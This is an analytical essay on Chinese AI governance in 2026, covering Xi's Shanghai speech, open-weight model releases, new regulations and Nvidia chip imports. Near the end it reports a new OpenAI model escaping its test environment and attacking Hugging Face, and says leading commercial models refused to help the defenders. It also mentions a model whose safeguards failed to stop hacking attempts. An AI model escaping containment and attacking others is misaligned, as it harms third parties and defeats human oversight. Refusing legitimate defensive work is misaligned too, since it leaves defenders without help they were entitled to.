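Publishing weights has commercial advantages too. Developers abroad can try the model for free, build products on it and keep their data off Chinese servers, and some will later pay for the official service. Z.ai gave paying subscribers GLM-5.2 three days early and then published everything, so it evidently still considered openness good for business. Companies can have commercial reasons either to publish or to withhold weights, so a Chinese company's decision to keep its next model closed would not by itself show that the government had told it to.

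### What the new rules covered

While officials discussed export limits in private, the binding AI rules they issued in the spring covered other matters. The newsletter AI Safety in China described two of them in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026).

On 10 April the CAC and four other agencies issued rules for AI companions, chatbots that people use as friends or romantic partners. The rules took effect on 15 July, two days before Xi's speech. They apply to services that provide "continuous emotional interaction" but not to tools such as tutoring bots and office assistants. Providers may not offer virtual partners or family members to minors. They need parental consent for users under 14 and must have separate modes for different age groups. If a user seems to be considering suicide, the provider must take "necessary intervention measures" and contact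 a guardian or emergency contact.

The December 2025 draft had been harsher, covering all "human-like" AI and requiring a human to take over the conversation in a crisis. As in 2023, regulators then removed duties that companies would have struggled to carry out at scale. Alice Zhu, a partner at the law firm Fangda Partners who has represented Alibaba, told The New York Times that some influential technology companies had gotten policies changed at the draft stage. A developer facing a strict draft on open models could therefore reasonably expect a milder final text.

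The ethics rules of 2 April, from the industry ministry and nine other bodies, are more relevant to frontier models because they apply before a product exists. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up ethics committees to review AI projects before they go ahead. The draft required committees only "where conditions permit", but the final text drops that exception. These organisations may hire an outside service centre to do the review. Certain high-risk projects also need a second review by experts, which the same service centre may not carry out.

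A committee could in principle object to a plan to train a model with dangerous abilities. But much depends on how it judges risk, and two state-linked institutes were still planning the standards for judging risk when the rules came out. AI Safety in China mentions no requirement in either set of rules that developers get a permit before publishing weights, or that a model first pass a test of its skill at hacking or biology. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 more than two months after the ethics rules appeared.

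China regulated its AI companies heavily, but its rules did little to address the risks that Mythos had raised. When Zhipu prepared its Hong Kong listing, it warned investors about the burden of complying with half a dozen or more AI regulations. In The New York Times, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment contrasted China's rules, which focus more on information control and data protection, with California's, which require companies to plan for the possibility that an AI system could escape human control or cause a large number of deaths.

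China was not close to passing a general AI law that would fill the gap. On 9 April, scholars at Nanjing University proposed a short "basic law", the third such draft from Chinese academics. It would classify AI activities as high-risk if they had capabilities, such as "cross-border diffusion", that could cause systemic risk. That description could fit a widely downloaded model. The same month, two articles in state media argued against a comprehensive law, one on the grounds that conditions were "not ripe".

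Chinese regulators can still change course quickly after an accident. In March 2025 three university students died in a crash while using Xiaomi's assisted-driving mode. Carmakers had expected approval for more advanced systems that year and had begun preparing for mass production, but regulators slowed the approvals, The Star reported. A serious cyberattack using a Chinese open-weight model could have a similar effect on AI policy, whatever the rules are at the time.

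### The ten days before the speech

The day after Reuters reported the talks, Xi spoke at a national science and technology conference in the Great Hall of the People in Beijing. The conference combined the award ceremony for the country's main science prizes with the assemblies of its two national academies. In China Information News' report, *国家科学技术奖励大会两院院士大会中国科协第十一次全国代表大会在京召开* (2026), most of the speech was about technological self-reliance and the goal of making China a leading scientific power by 2035.

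Xi also said technologies such as AI were developing and spreading faster, and that their "double-edged sword" effect was "increasingly evident". He asked officials to coordinate development and security, follow new technologies closely and keep them "safe and controllable". Two days later, Trivium China argued in *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) that his tone had shifted from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong".

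The wording supports Trivium's view. In January Xi spoke of latent hazards, and by July he was describing effects that were already visible. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group also noticed that he gave AI safety more substantial attention at the science conference than leaders usually do. But the passage is short, and he did not say which harms he meant. He could have meant job losses, fraud with fake videos or Mythos.

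On 13 July the foreign ministry announced that Xi would give the keynote in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *Xi to attend opening ceremony of 2026 World AI Conference* (2026). Two days later *Qiushi* published *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology forever be a tool of humans", 2026), an essay under the pen name Wen Ping. This is probably the essay Arcesati discusses, although she dates it to the day before the speech.

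Wen quotes Xi's "double-edged sword" remark and builds an argument about human control around it. Wen fears that people will give up their judgement and accept whatever an algorithm produces. If AI decides who gets information, resources and opportunities, and ordinary people can neither understand nor challenge it, they become "data nodes". Wen draws on Marx's view that machines extend human abilities and should not come to rule over people, and on Confucius's remark that a gentleman is not a vessel, meaning a utensil with a single use.

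Wen wants faster lawmaking, clear norms for data collection and model evaluation, ethics reviews from research through to use, and ways to hold companies accountable. A regulator could cite the essay to support testing models before release, but Wen does not discuss open weights, cyberattacks or systems that resist being switched off. Arcesati thought the essay's idea of human control was broader than the one common in Western debates about superintelligence, because it includes preserving human judgement and power. An official who shared Wen's concerns might well address recommendation algorithms and automated decisions about jobs or loans before the publication of model weights.

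## 17 July 2026: what Xi said

Xi spent most of the Shanghai speech on what countries should do together. He opened with a short history of technology and four questions for the international community. He then made four points about how all countries should handle AI: innovate openly, guard against risk, protect cultural diversity and improve global governance. Next he described China's AI industry and rules, and announced help for developing countries. He closed by warning about the speed of the technology.

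Only one sentence in the Chinese text of Xi's speech describes China's own AI rules. Anyone predicting regulation from the speech therefore has to rely on sentences that Xi addressed to every country, and decide how far he also meant them for Chinese officials. The official English in the bilingual text also departs from the Chinese in several of the passages that matter most for regulation.

| Chinese | Official English | Closer translation | Addressed to |
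|---|---|---|---|
| 治理如何跟上 | "through adaptive governance" | How can governance keep up? | All countries |
| 推动构建……体系 | "put in place" systems | Promote the building of systems | All countries |
| 筑牢安全底线 | "strengthen the line of security" | Firmly hold the bottom line of safety | All countries |
| 发展和安全并重 | "great emphasis on safety and security" | Equal emphasis on development and security | China, describing itself |
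| 监管治理的尺度越要精准把握 | "precise and effective" oversight | The more precisely we must judge how far to regulate | No stated subject |
| 防范失控的措施越要及时完善 | "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" | The more promptly we must improve measures against loss of control | No stated subject |

The English translation is sometimes stricter than the Chinese and sometimes milder. "Put in place" is firmer than the Chinese verb, but the translated closing warning omits the link between the speed of AI and the need for control.

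### The four questions

Xi asked how people should get along with machines that begin to think, and how to guarantee security when algorithms take part in decisions. He also asked how governance can keep up when technology challenges ethics, and how everyone can benefit when the divide between countries keeps widening. In Chinese, the third question implies that the rules lag behind the technology. The official English translation already contains an answer, "adaptive governance". A more literal translation edited by Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Xi, 2026), keeps that implication: "how is governance to keep up?"

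Neither the 2023 initiative nor the official summary of the April 2025 Politburo session contains a similar question about thinking machines. The question does not necessarily express fear. Arcesati, in the DigiChina collection, connects it with a vision the leadership has developed over a decade, in which people working with machine intelligence make the economy grow.

Two days later, Xinhua, the state news agency, published an official commentary on Xi's second point. Its reporters wrote about machines that "think for themselves" and algorithms deeply involved in public decisions. They listed as dangers biased algorithms that widen the digital divide, filter bubbles that trap people in a narrow view of the world, and the abuse of personal data. Chinese regulators had worked on such problems for years. Despite mentioning thinking machines, the reporters did not include superintelligence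 in their list.

### The line on open source

Under his first point, Xi asked countries to seize a historic opportunity and "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". The English translation is close to the Chinese here. This was the speech's only mention of open source, and Sheehan reads it as restating the existing position. He also warns against counting every reference to "openness" as support for open models, because Chinese officials often use the word when discussing trade and investment.

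Xi's wording in Shanghai was slightly less definite than China's in 2023. The *Global AI Governance Initiative*, which Xi announced that year, called on the world to make AI technologies available to the public "under open-source terms", in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' English text. In Shanghai, Xi used the set phrase 开源开放 ("open source and openness") without saying what countries should open. A government could follow that advice by supporting the release of small models, software tools or datasets while its companies kept their strongest models closed.

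Sheehan had expected a stronger endorsement if the leadership were fully committed to open source. Open models are China's best selling point abroad, and Xi addressed large parts of the speech to countries that might adopt them. He also had a new example available in Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot said the model's 2.8 trillion parameters would make it the world's largest open-source model (Ng and Chan, 2026, *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*). DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion. Sheehan concluded that China would not immediately abandon open source, but he did not treat Xi's line as major news for or against it.

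### Laws, monitoring and two kinds of risk

Xi's second point was about risk. He called for laws and regulations, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI is "always under human control". He had already asked the Politburo for the same monitoring, warning and response systems in April 2025 and January 2026, and in Shanghai he recommended them to every country.

Xi is addressing other governments here, so this passage is weaker evidence of a coming Chinese law than it first appears. He can instruct Chinese ministries to draft a law, but he can only encourage other governments to do so, and the Chinese verb, "promote the building of", fits encouragement. Still, an official in Beijing would find it hard to argue against China building something Xi had just recommended to the world.

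Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group thought the passage's position was significant. Leaders used to leave safety until the end of their remarks on AI or mention it briefly in a list of other governance topics, but Xi made it the second of his four points. Sheehan picked out the phrase 安全底线, officially translated as "line of security". It literally means "safety bottom line", and "bottom-line thinking" is a core theme in Chinese discussions of national security.

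The most technical phrase in the speech is "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险). Sheehan believes it became prominent with TC260's Framework 2.0 in September 2025. In that framework, inherent risks are poor training data and flaws in models and algorithms. Secondary risks arise from misuse and from AI's effects on the real world and on people's thinking, and Framework 2.0 says some of these could be catastrophic. It also describes risks that appear when companies build AI into networks and products, but Xi did not mention these separately.

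Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its bills. If the agent misreads an invoice and pays the wrong supplier, that is an inherent risk. If criminals use the same agent to run thousands of frauds, or if clerks lose their jobs because it works well, those are secondary risks. A regulator can look for inherent risks by testing the model. To look for secondary risks, it also has to watch how people use the model after release, which is much harder when anyone can download the weights.

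Arcesati reads the distinction as one sign that Xi might be concerned about safety flaws in the design of models. But official writers do not always use the phrase so carefully. The conference's chair issued a statement on the day of the speech, and People's Daily printed it beside Xi's text. One sentence mentions "problems" with technology ethics, data security and regulatory systems. Xinhua's reporters opened their commentary with almost the same sentence, but replaced "problems" with "inherent and secondary risks". A regulatory system is neither a flaw in a model nor an effect of using one, so the reporters seem to have used the phrase as a general term for whatever can go wrong.

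### China's own rules

Most of Xi's one sentence on Chinese regulation came from his remarks of April 2025. In CSIS's translation of the official summary of those remarks, he told officials to "hasten to formulate and improve" laws and regulations, policies, norms for applications and ethical standards, and to ensure that AI was safe, reliable and controllable. In Shanghai he repeated the list in the same order, but dropped the word "hasten" and said that China was "continuously improving" these rules.

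There are at least two possible explanations. Xi may have wanted foreign governments to see China as a responsible AI power, which would give him little reason to tell them that it urgently needs more laws. Or the leadership may have become less eager for new legislation in the fifteen months between the two speeches. The wording alone can't confirm either explanation, but it doesn't suggest that Xi announced a Chinese AI law in Shanghai. When Xinhua's reporters explained this part of the speech, they listed existing measures: the amended Cybersecurity Law, special rules for generative AI and deep synthesis (AI-made or altered media), and standards on ethics.

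The same sentence contains the "equal emphasis" formula, which is translated loosely in the official English version. The foreign ministry had translated the same Chinese phrase exactly in the 2023 initiative, as "equal emphasis on development and security". The initiative asked all countries to follow this principle, while in Shanghai Xi said that China always followed it.

He ended the passage by comparing AI to a *qianlima* (千里马), a legendary horse that can run a thousand *li*, or about 500 kilometres, in a day, and said China wants it to run both fast and steadily. Xinhua's reporters explained that speed and steadiness support each other, and that making AI trustworthy did not mean putting shackles on its development. Xi had made the same argument about security and development in 2014, and the new comparison does not make it easier to apply to a single model.

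### The closing warning

Near the end, Xi quoted an ancient saying that a wise person "adapts to changes" and a knowledgeable one acts according to circumstances. He then said the faster AI advances, the more firmly people must keep it on a course that benefits humanity, the more precisely they must judge how far to regulate it, and the more promptly they must improve measures against loss of control. He repeated the Chinese word for "the more" (越) in each clause, tying the need for control to the speed of progress. The official English translation describes AI as advancing at "a staggering speed" and then lists the duties without making that link explicit.

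The passage has no stated subject, but the most natural reading is that Xi was addressing everyone, China included. He had just announced aid for developing countries, and in the next sentence he asked for "human wisdom and international consensus" to guide AI. His words on regulation could also support more than one policy, and a company opposing a licensing system could quote them almost as easily as a regulator proposing one. The Chinese term 尺度 means a measure or yardstick, and judging it precisely can mean avoiding excessive rules as well as tightening weak ones.

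Sheehan found the language significantly stronger than the usual official references to "agile governance". He took the saying to mean that Xi had described the current plan, but that China must be ready to change it if the technology or circumstances changed. He admitted that he might be reading too much into a quotation. If he is right, the reservation also applies to open source. He wrote that these closing sentences made him more hesitant about the earlier endorsement.

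Arcesati considered the explicit reference to "loss of control" (失控) the new and more interesting part, because in January Xi had applied the term only to future technologies in general. Officials had promised for years to keep AI under human control, and TC260 had discussed what might happen if they failed, but Xi's public use of the term gave the concern much more political authority.

### Several meanings of control

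"Controllable" (可控) is one of the oldest terms in Chinese AI policy, and its meaning has shifted. According to Sheehan, officials in the 2010s used it vaguely to mean state control over the technology that AI depends on. Explicit concern about humanity losing control of AI appeared in the early 2020s, and officials now also use the term for industrial systems. Arcesati says it can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

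The summary of the April 2025 Politburo session uses "controllable" in two of these senses. Xi first asked for an "autonomous, controllable" system of AI hardware and software, in a passage about high-end chips and basic software. The aim there was to depend less on foreign suppliers. He later asked officials to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable", which concerns how the technology behaves and how people use it. A model trained entirely on Chinese chips could meet the first requirement and fail the second.

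"Loss of control" is just as broad. It can describe an AI system that opens the wrong valve in a chemical plant, a model that resists being switched off, or a state that can no longer govern how people use a technology. These need different remedies. Factory regulators can require manual overrides, model developers can test for deception and self-copying before release, and a government worried about its own authority may limit who has access.

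Arcesati thinks Xi probably meant AI systems that misbehave, but she found no clear sign that China's leaders share the international AI safety community's concern about alignment, the problem of making a system pursue the goals its developers intend. In Xinhua's commentary, reporters wrote of preventing AI from going out of control and "biting back" (反噬) at human well-being, but did not describe how that might happen. Sheehan notes that technical and policy work on loss of control is at a relatively early stage, and expects that Xi's words could greatly help people working on it. Xi's words could also help people working on factory safety or online content.

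### No threshold, timetable or promise

Xi did not say how capable a model must be before special rules apply, or when China would introduce such rules. He placed no duty on developers, whereas the 2023 initiative called on "R&D entities" to make AI more explainable and predictable and to ensure that it remained under human control. Xi repeated the words about human control but did not say who should ensure it, and he left out the initiative's call for risk-based testing.

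Xi encouraged open source in general but did not promise that Chinese companies could keep publishing the weights of their strongest models. His remarks are compatible with requiring permits for some releases, delaying others, or adding no new restrictions. His only numerical commitments concerned foreign countries.

### The international programme

Xi objected to "overstretching" national security in AI and to placing one country's security above that of others. Ng and Chan describe this as a longstanding complaint, made amid American-led restrictions on technology. It could become awkward for Beijing if MOFCOM restricted foreign access to Chinese models. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, AI cooperation centres with six international groupings, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. He also celebrated the founding of the World AI Cooperation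 Organization, an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries had signed its founding agreement the day before, including Russia, Brazil, ten African states and twelve Asian ones, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). By 9 November, it had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, but the foreign ministry was still working to get the body running. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng and Chan that the organisation could be seen as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. Two Chinese agencies also published documents for this foreign audience. The state planning agency issued an action plan on AI cooperation, and the CAC issued an initiative on the global governance of AI agents. Johanna Costigan of DigiChina pointed to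 lines in them about scientific goods for the Global South and respect for "diverse governance models".

### The chair's statement

The chair's statement contained the most specific official language on frontier models at the conference. The fifteen-point statement does not bind governments or companies, but it added conditions where Xi had spoken in general terms.

On open source, they wanted countries to encourage a shared ecosystem "in a responsible manner" (以负责任的方式), respect companies' own choices and protect intellectual property. Xi endorsed open source without these conditions. A regulator could cite the call for responsibility to justify holding back dangerous weights, and a company that preferred to sell access to a closed model could cite the respect for companies' choices.

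The statement also warned that advances in frontier AI were complicating cybersecurity and could threaten finance, electricity, communications and transport. It asked the world's leading AI companies to develop the technology cautiously, fit large models with the necessary guardrails and deploy frontier models safely. These concerns closely match the worries that Mythos had prompted three months earlier, although the statement names no model or company. "Leading" companies could mean the American laboratories, the Chinese developers catching up with them, or both.

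Guardrails and open weights are hard to combine because users can retrain a model to remove its guardrails. The drafters supported both without discussing this conflict. They suggested that governments explore tiered management, an idea also in the 2023 initiative. This would let regulators set strict conditions for the most capable models and leave smaller ones alone. The drafters were more specific about AI agents, asking for clear limits on what an agent may decide, a way to trace its actions, and warnings about risks.

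## July and August 2026: Trivium's reading and the alternatives

Kendra Schaefer explained her reading of the speech three times in the second half of July. Trivium China published her weekly note on 25 July, and DigiChina ran a version adapted from the firm's daily technology newsletter. She went into more detail on the Trivium China podcast with Andrew Polk, the firm's co-founder. She sounded more certain about coming regulation on the podcast than in the note, and she ranked Beijing's priorities differently in the two written versions.

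### Why Beijing would keep open source

Schaefer sees open models as a rare chance to export Chinese technology. On the podcast she said people in China had hoped for 15 years to build a technology "stack" (the layers from chips to software) that foreigners would adopt instead of the American one. TikTok, Temu and Shein did well abroad, but each faced a larger and richer American competitor. Chinese open models have few such rivals. American companies sell excellent closed models, but customers who want a cheap model they can control mostly have to choose a Chinese one. Schaefer concludes in her note that Beijing will press this advantage for as long as it can.

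Figures in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) support her point about demand. Downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025, and developers have built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Cheung and Wang also quote a Chinese law professor, Zhang Huibin, who expects countries that adopt Chinese models to also accept Chinese technical standards, which he calls "using technology to carry rules".

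Schaefer wrote in the DigiChina version that Beijing could cultivate "global dependency" on Chinese technology. Open weights are an odd tool for that, since a company that has downloaded a model can run it for years without paying or consulting anyone in China. Beijing gains lasting influence only if users also buy Chinese services or adopt Chinese standards. There is some evidence that they are buying services. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) report in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an Asia Society collection, that a growing share of Chinese AI companies' revenue comes from abroad.

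Schaefer then argues that Xi wants AI to serve social development and stability, so Beijing will regulate it more and will put its long-term development ahead of rushing to build the most advanced model. She expects the contest with the United States to last a decade. She thinks the winner will be the country whose technology developing countries rely on, whose rules others follow and whose industries make the best use of AI.

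China may also be patient because it has no choice. If its government expects to lose a short race, it has good reason to describe the race as a long one, whatever it thinks about stability. According to Cheung and Wang, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result. The four largest American technology companies spent at least US$350 billion on AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts spent less than US$40 billion.

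### Stability, development and near-term gains

In the weekly note, Schaefer wrote that China would compete "with stability ranked ahead of any near-term gains". In the DigiChina version, she expected Beijing to put "both development and stability" ahead of near-term gains. The second wording is closer to Xi's formula of equal emphasis, and it rules out a conclusion that a reader of the note alone might draw, that security now outranks growth.

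Both versions put companies' competitive interests last. Under either one, a company that wanted to publish a powerful model this month to beat a rival would have to wait if officials wanted two months to repair the software of China's banks first.

A permanent ban would be a harder case because, if each generation of open models is more dangerous than the last, it would protect stability but give up the foreign users whom Schaefer considers the prize of the next decade. Both goals are long-term, so we can't tell from either version which one China would put first.

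The ranking is also Schaefer's inference, since Xi did not put stability above anything. She said on the podcast that leaders often list principles in order of importance, and that Xi's first point was openness and his second was risk. That order would put openness ahead of safety, which fits poorly with her note. She also took Xi's sentence on open source as a statement of China's own intentions, although he addressed it to all countries.

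### Five claims that events can test

Schaefer made enough predictions for later events to show whether she was right.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Open releases continue | Companies keep publishing the weights of their strongest models | Officials allow only small or old models to be open |
| Testing before release grows | Regulators require tests for dangerous abilities such as hacking | The required tests still cover mainly content |
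| Rules on publishing weights tighten | Developers need a permit, a review or a waiting period | Binding rules still leave weights out |
| New AI laws follow | The legislature or the State Council adopts binding AI rules | Only guidance and voluntary standards appear |
| Beijing accepts slower releases | Officials hold back a model at a commercial cost | Companies alone decide on delays |

She was more sure of some of the five than others. In DigiChina she called more testing and stricter release rules the "most likely" result in the immediate future. The weekly note says only that China will "potentially" put stronger controls on open models and their weights. On the podcast she predicted a "very sharp uptick" in regulation. She had no doubt that Beijing wanted to control the pace of releases, but she could not say how it would do so.

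She guessed that Beijing would choose something like a staged release. Anyone could use a new model online at once, but the developer would have to pass a strict security assessment or obtain a licence before publishing the weights. She thought this likely because Chinese technology regulators usually look for a middle way when interests conflict. A staged release would reconcile the claim that open releases will continue with the claim that rules will tighten.

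Several other analysts also expected open releases to continue, so new models on Hugging Face would not show that Trivium's reading is the right one. Its claim about slower releases is more distinctive, but supporting it requires evidence of why releases were delayed, as well as evidence that they were. Schaefer gave reasons why a delay might have nothing to do with a considered preference for stability. She said MOFCOM is "just terrible" at granting export approvals on time, and that licences for rare earths (metals used in magnets and electronics) ran late even when the buyer, the seller and the ministry all wanted the deal.

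She also recalled the CAC's controls on sending data abroad, which caused a backlog lasting two and a half years. Companies could export only safe data, but nobody had told officials which data were safe, so they stopped approving anything. MOFCOM has no expertise in AI safety either, she said, and would have to rely on someone else's tests. If a model waited six months for MOFCOM's approval, the delay would come from officials' fear of blame rather than from leaders weighing stability against growth.

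A delay may also do less harm than it seems. Most companies only need a model good enough for jobs such as processing documents. Schaefer thought they might soon keep one model for a couple of years, so few customers would notice if a regulator spent six months reviewing a new one.

### Had releases already slowed?

The weekly note says its reading helps explain Beijing's "willingness to slow model releases", but gives no example. The clearest case was in 2023. Matt Sheehan said in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a podcast discussion recorded shortly before the speech, that companies held models back for three to six months that year while regulators wrote the generative AI rules and worked through the first approvals. He said the system had since become a heavy compliance burden and no longer meant "a hard no".

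In spring 2026 several companies did hold back weights. AI Productivity's *Chinese AI Labs Are All Withholding Open-Source Models at the Same Time* (2026) reported that six models from companies including Z.ai, MiniMax and Alibaba were awaiting open release in early April, and that the companies gave very similar explanations. The site suggested regulatory pressure as a possible cause but had no evidence for it. Webster thinks Alibaba kept its most powerful Qwen 3.6 model closed for business reasons, because it has a large cloud service to sell. With Qwen 3.8, Alibaba resumed publishing the weights of its top models and asked outside companies that host them for a share of their revenue. The heads of Chinese AI laboratories told Graylin in Shanghai that the government had not pressed them to close their weights. They may have had reasons to say so to a foreign visitor, but Alibaba's return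 to open weights fits their account.

The notes to Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech* (2026) describe Kimi K3 as the fourth arguably frontier-level Chinese release in a single month. Cheung and Wang record that Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July and uploaded the full weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule. The upload came two days after Trivium's note. The eleven-day gap resembles the staged release Schaefer had in mind, but nothing suggests that officials imposed it.

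The talks between MOFCOM and the companies are therefore the main evidence that Beijing was willing to slow releases. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026), published on 8 July, explained the talks as a response to American policy. The American government was working with developers to control access to models like Mythos, and Beijing wanted to be able to do the same. China's regulators had no standard way to block a model before release or to decide who could use it. The talks therefore show that officials wanted such a power, but not that they had used it.

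Concern about technology leaking abroad explains the talks at least as well as concern about stability does. On the podcast, Schaefer listed three things Beijing had to balance: competitiveness, security and "controllability", by which she meant control over technology leaving the country. Meta's purchase of Manus had shown officials that they lacked the means to refuse such deals, and they now wondered whether a foreign company could extract valuable know-how from published weights.

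### The hard line on Nvidia chips

Trivium's other evidence concerned the H200, an AI processor from the American company Nvidia. It is older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips but better for training models than anything made in China. President Trump cleared it for sale to China in December 2025, and the US Commerce Department then approved about ten Chinese buyers. But Beijing was now holding up the chips, and on 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the quantity shipped so far was "trivial", according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

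The hard line was real but already softening when Schaefer wrote. On 9 July, Feng (2026) reported in *Game-changer?* that the government planned to let selected companies buy limited numbers of the chips, but they would have to explain why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs. Analysts told Feng that Beijing wanted to relieve a shortage of chips for training frontier models while Chinese manufacturers caught up.

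According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, officials had told companies in July that they could buy some H200s for training, but wanted them to favour Chinese processors for running finished models. Self-reliance explains this plan much better than caution about powerful AI does. Everyday use of AI makes up a large and steady market, which Chinese chipmakers need in order to grow. If Beijing had limited imports to slow the race to the frontier, it would have restricted training chips first.

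Later events support the same conclusion. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, under licences granted case by case. Each company had to keep most of its American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside mainland China, but chips in data centres abroad can train the same models. Graylin found that Chinese companies still trained their frontier models largely on Blackwell-class hardware through partners overseas. The restrictions limited how much American equipment China installed at home much more than they limited what its companies could build.

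AsiaOne reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong by early November, and that several large internet companies had received around 10,000 each. If all ten approved buyers had received that many, the total would have been 100,000, a sixth of the stockpile. AsiaOne attributed Beijing's reluctance to concern about dependence on American technology. On 17 November, a day after Washington issued new export rules, Nvidia announced that it would stop selling the H200 in China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The halt gave support to officials who had warned against relying on a supplier that Washington could cut off.

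The episode supports one part of Schaefer's argument, because Beijing made its companies wait for chips they badly wanted in the hope of a stronger domestic industry later. On the podcast she attributed the delay to self-sufficiency and called it a somewhat ideological bet that "did not make sense from a purely tech competitive perspective". She used it as a warning that Beijing might talk itself into a bad decision on open weights. Under Xi's broad idea of national security, dependence on a foreign supplier could itself count as a threat to stability, but if stability includes self-reliance, almost any industrial policy would be evidence of a concern for stability.

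### Had Beijing decided anything?

Schaefer drew more from Xi's sentence on open source than Sheehan, who saw only the existing policy restated. The timing is the best argument for Schaefer's reading. Reuters had reported the talks on overseas access ten days earlier, and companies were waiting for a sign. Xi could have left the policy out or added a condition, so repeating it then was more informative than it would have been a year before. But it is still weak evidence about future models, the subject of the talks.

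Before the speech, Sheehan told ChinaTalk that he doubted Beijing would impose wide controls on open source. Openness had helped Chinese companies, and since 2023 it had let Beijing present itself as the country that shares AI while the United States withholds it. If officials did slow releases, he expected them to preserve that story by saying that China was still sharing but doing some security checks first. He and Schaefer made nearly the same prediction, although she put more weight on the new regulation and he put more on continuity.

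Sheehan also had a theory that Beijing cracks down on its technology companies when it feels confident and does not need them, as in the years before ChatGPT, and gives them more freedom when it fears falling behind. DeepSeek's success has made the government confident again. On this theory, officials will become more willing to interfere with Chinese models as the models improve, even if the models pose no new danger.

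Webster's view that the government is still undecided is hard to refute because almost any policy could follow a period of indecision. But he also proposed a test, under which officials should curb open releases only when security risks they cannot reduce by other means outweigh the economic and reputational benefits. Schaefer's ranking has no such threshold. Webster also asked what might lead officials to cross that threshold.

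### What might trigger a clampdown

Webster sets aside political dissent, a trigger people often mention, because the state watches China's internet so closely. If discontent were too widespread for the state to contain, the Party would be in danger with or without AI.

He takes cyberattacks more seriously. An American and British government analysis rated recent Chinese models well behind the best American ones at hacking, but found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop ways to break into systems. Chinese officials let Moonshot publish it anyway. A model as capable as Mythos might change their minds, but Webster doubts that capability alone would be enough. Anthropic used a team of experts and a great deal of computing power to get its alarming results with Mythos. An open model would create a new threat only if someone who wanted to attack China had the skill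 and hardware but lacked the model. The American government does not fit that description, because it already has better tools.

An engineer at Zhipu similarly told Cheung and Wang that most people lack the computing power to use the largest models dangerously, and that the one country that has it also has stronger models of its own. Trivium China had described a gap in this reasoning on 8 July, which is that some American groups cannot get access to the best American models and could use an open Chinese one against China. They could also use it against a third country, which would then blame Beijing. Webster also mentions the damage to China's reputation and compares it to the recriminations over Covid.

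Webster's next trigger is a biological or chemical weapon. A demonstration that a language model could help someone design a new pathogen, especially one carried out in a laboratory, might alarm leaders enough to act. They would still have alternatives to a ban, such as having developers keep dangerous information out of the training data or train the model to refuse. These measures are weaker for open models, but Webster is discussing what Chinese officials would consider sufficient.

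Finally, Beijing may be watching the United States. The consensus in Silicon Valley is that the best open Chinese models are about six months behind the leading American ones, so Americans should run into extraordinary dangers first. Chinese officials may believe they will have time to block a release or allow it only with specific safeguards.

An incident of this sort had just happened in July, when a new OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Schaefer said on the Trivium China podcast that Hugging Face investigated with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 because the leading commercial models could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and refused to help. Moonshot published K3's weights within days of the news. Officials may have judged that K3 could not do what the OpenAI model had done, or they may not have had time to judge. If they didn't have time, that is a serious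 problem for a strategy of waiting for American accidents, which works only if the Americans disclose what happened and nobody in China has already published a comparable model.

Webster also thought that analysts who keep asking why Beijing has not closed its models are wrongly assuming it should have done so by now. He compared them to the American scholars who spent years asking when a richer China would become democratic.

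### Tiers in place of a ban

Kristy Loke, who studies China's AI governance and contributed to Graylin and colleagues' collection, also thinks outsiders expect too much panic from Beijing. She sees openness as a long-term strategy that grew out of a decade of American restrictions and culminated in the speech. She counts sharing know-how and infrastructure as part of openness, so she considers the future of open weights "almost beside the point". For powerful open models, she expects risk tiers, tests before release, disclosure, and monitoring after release. If that balance holds, she sees little incentive for a blanket ban.

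Cheung and Wang found growing support for tiers among Chinese legal scholars, and by late July a commentary account run by the state broadcaster was explaining the idea to the public. They stress that the idea had not reached legislation. They also give a reason, missing from most accounts of the debate, why security officials might want to keep open weights. A bank, a ministry or the army can run an open model offline on secret data, and no supplier can switch it off. A closed Chinese model would keep the data in the country but leave users dependent on the company that runs it.

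Even without a blanket ban, officials could still keep the most capable models closed. One of the scholars, Huang Li, wants a list of models whose weights nobody may publish. It would cover any model that could help someone work out how to make biological or chemical weapons, or whose published weights could be used to find weaknesses in computer systems. Good coding models already find such weaknesses, so a strict official could apply Huang's list to every frontier model while thousands of smaller ones stayed open. Loke would still be right that there was no blanket ban, but foreign users would lose the models they cared about most. How much they lose depends on where officials draw the line, and CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) warns that without reliable ways to measure dangerous abilities, officials will sometimes draw it in the wrong place.

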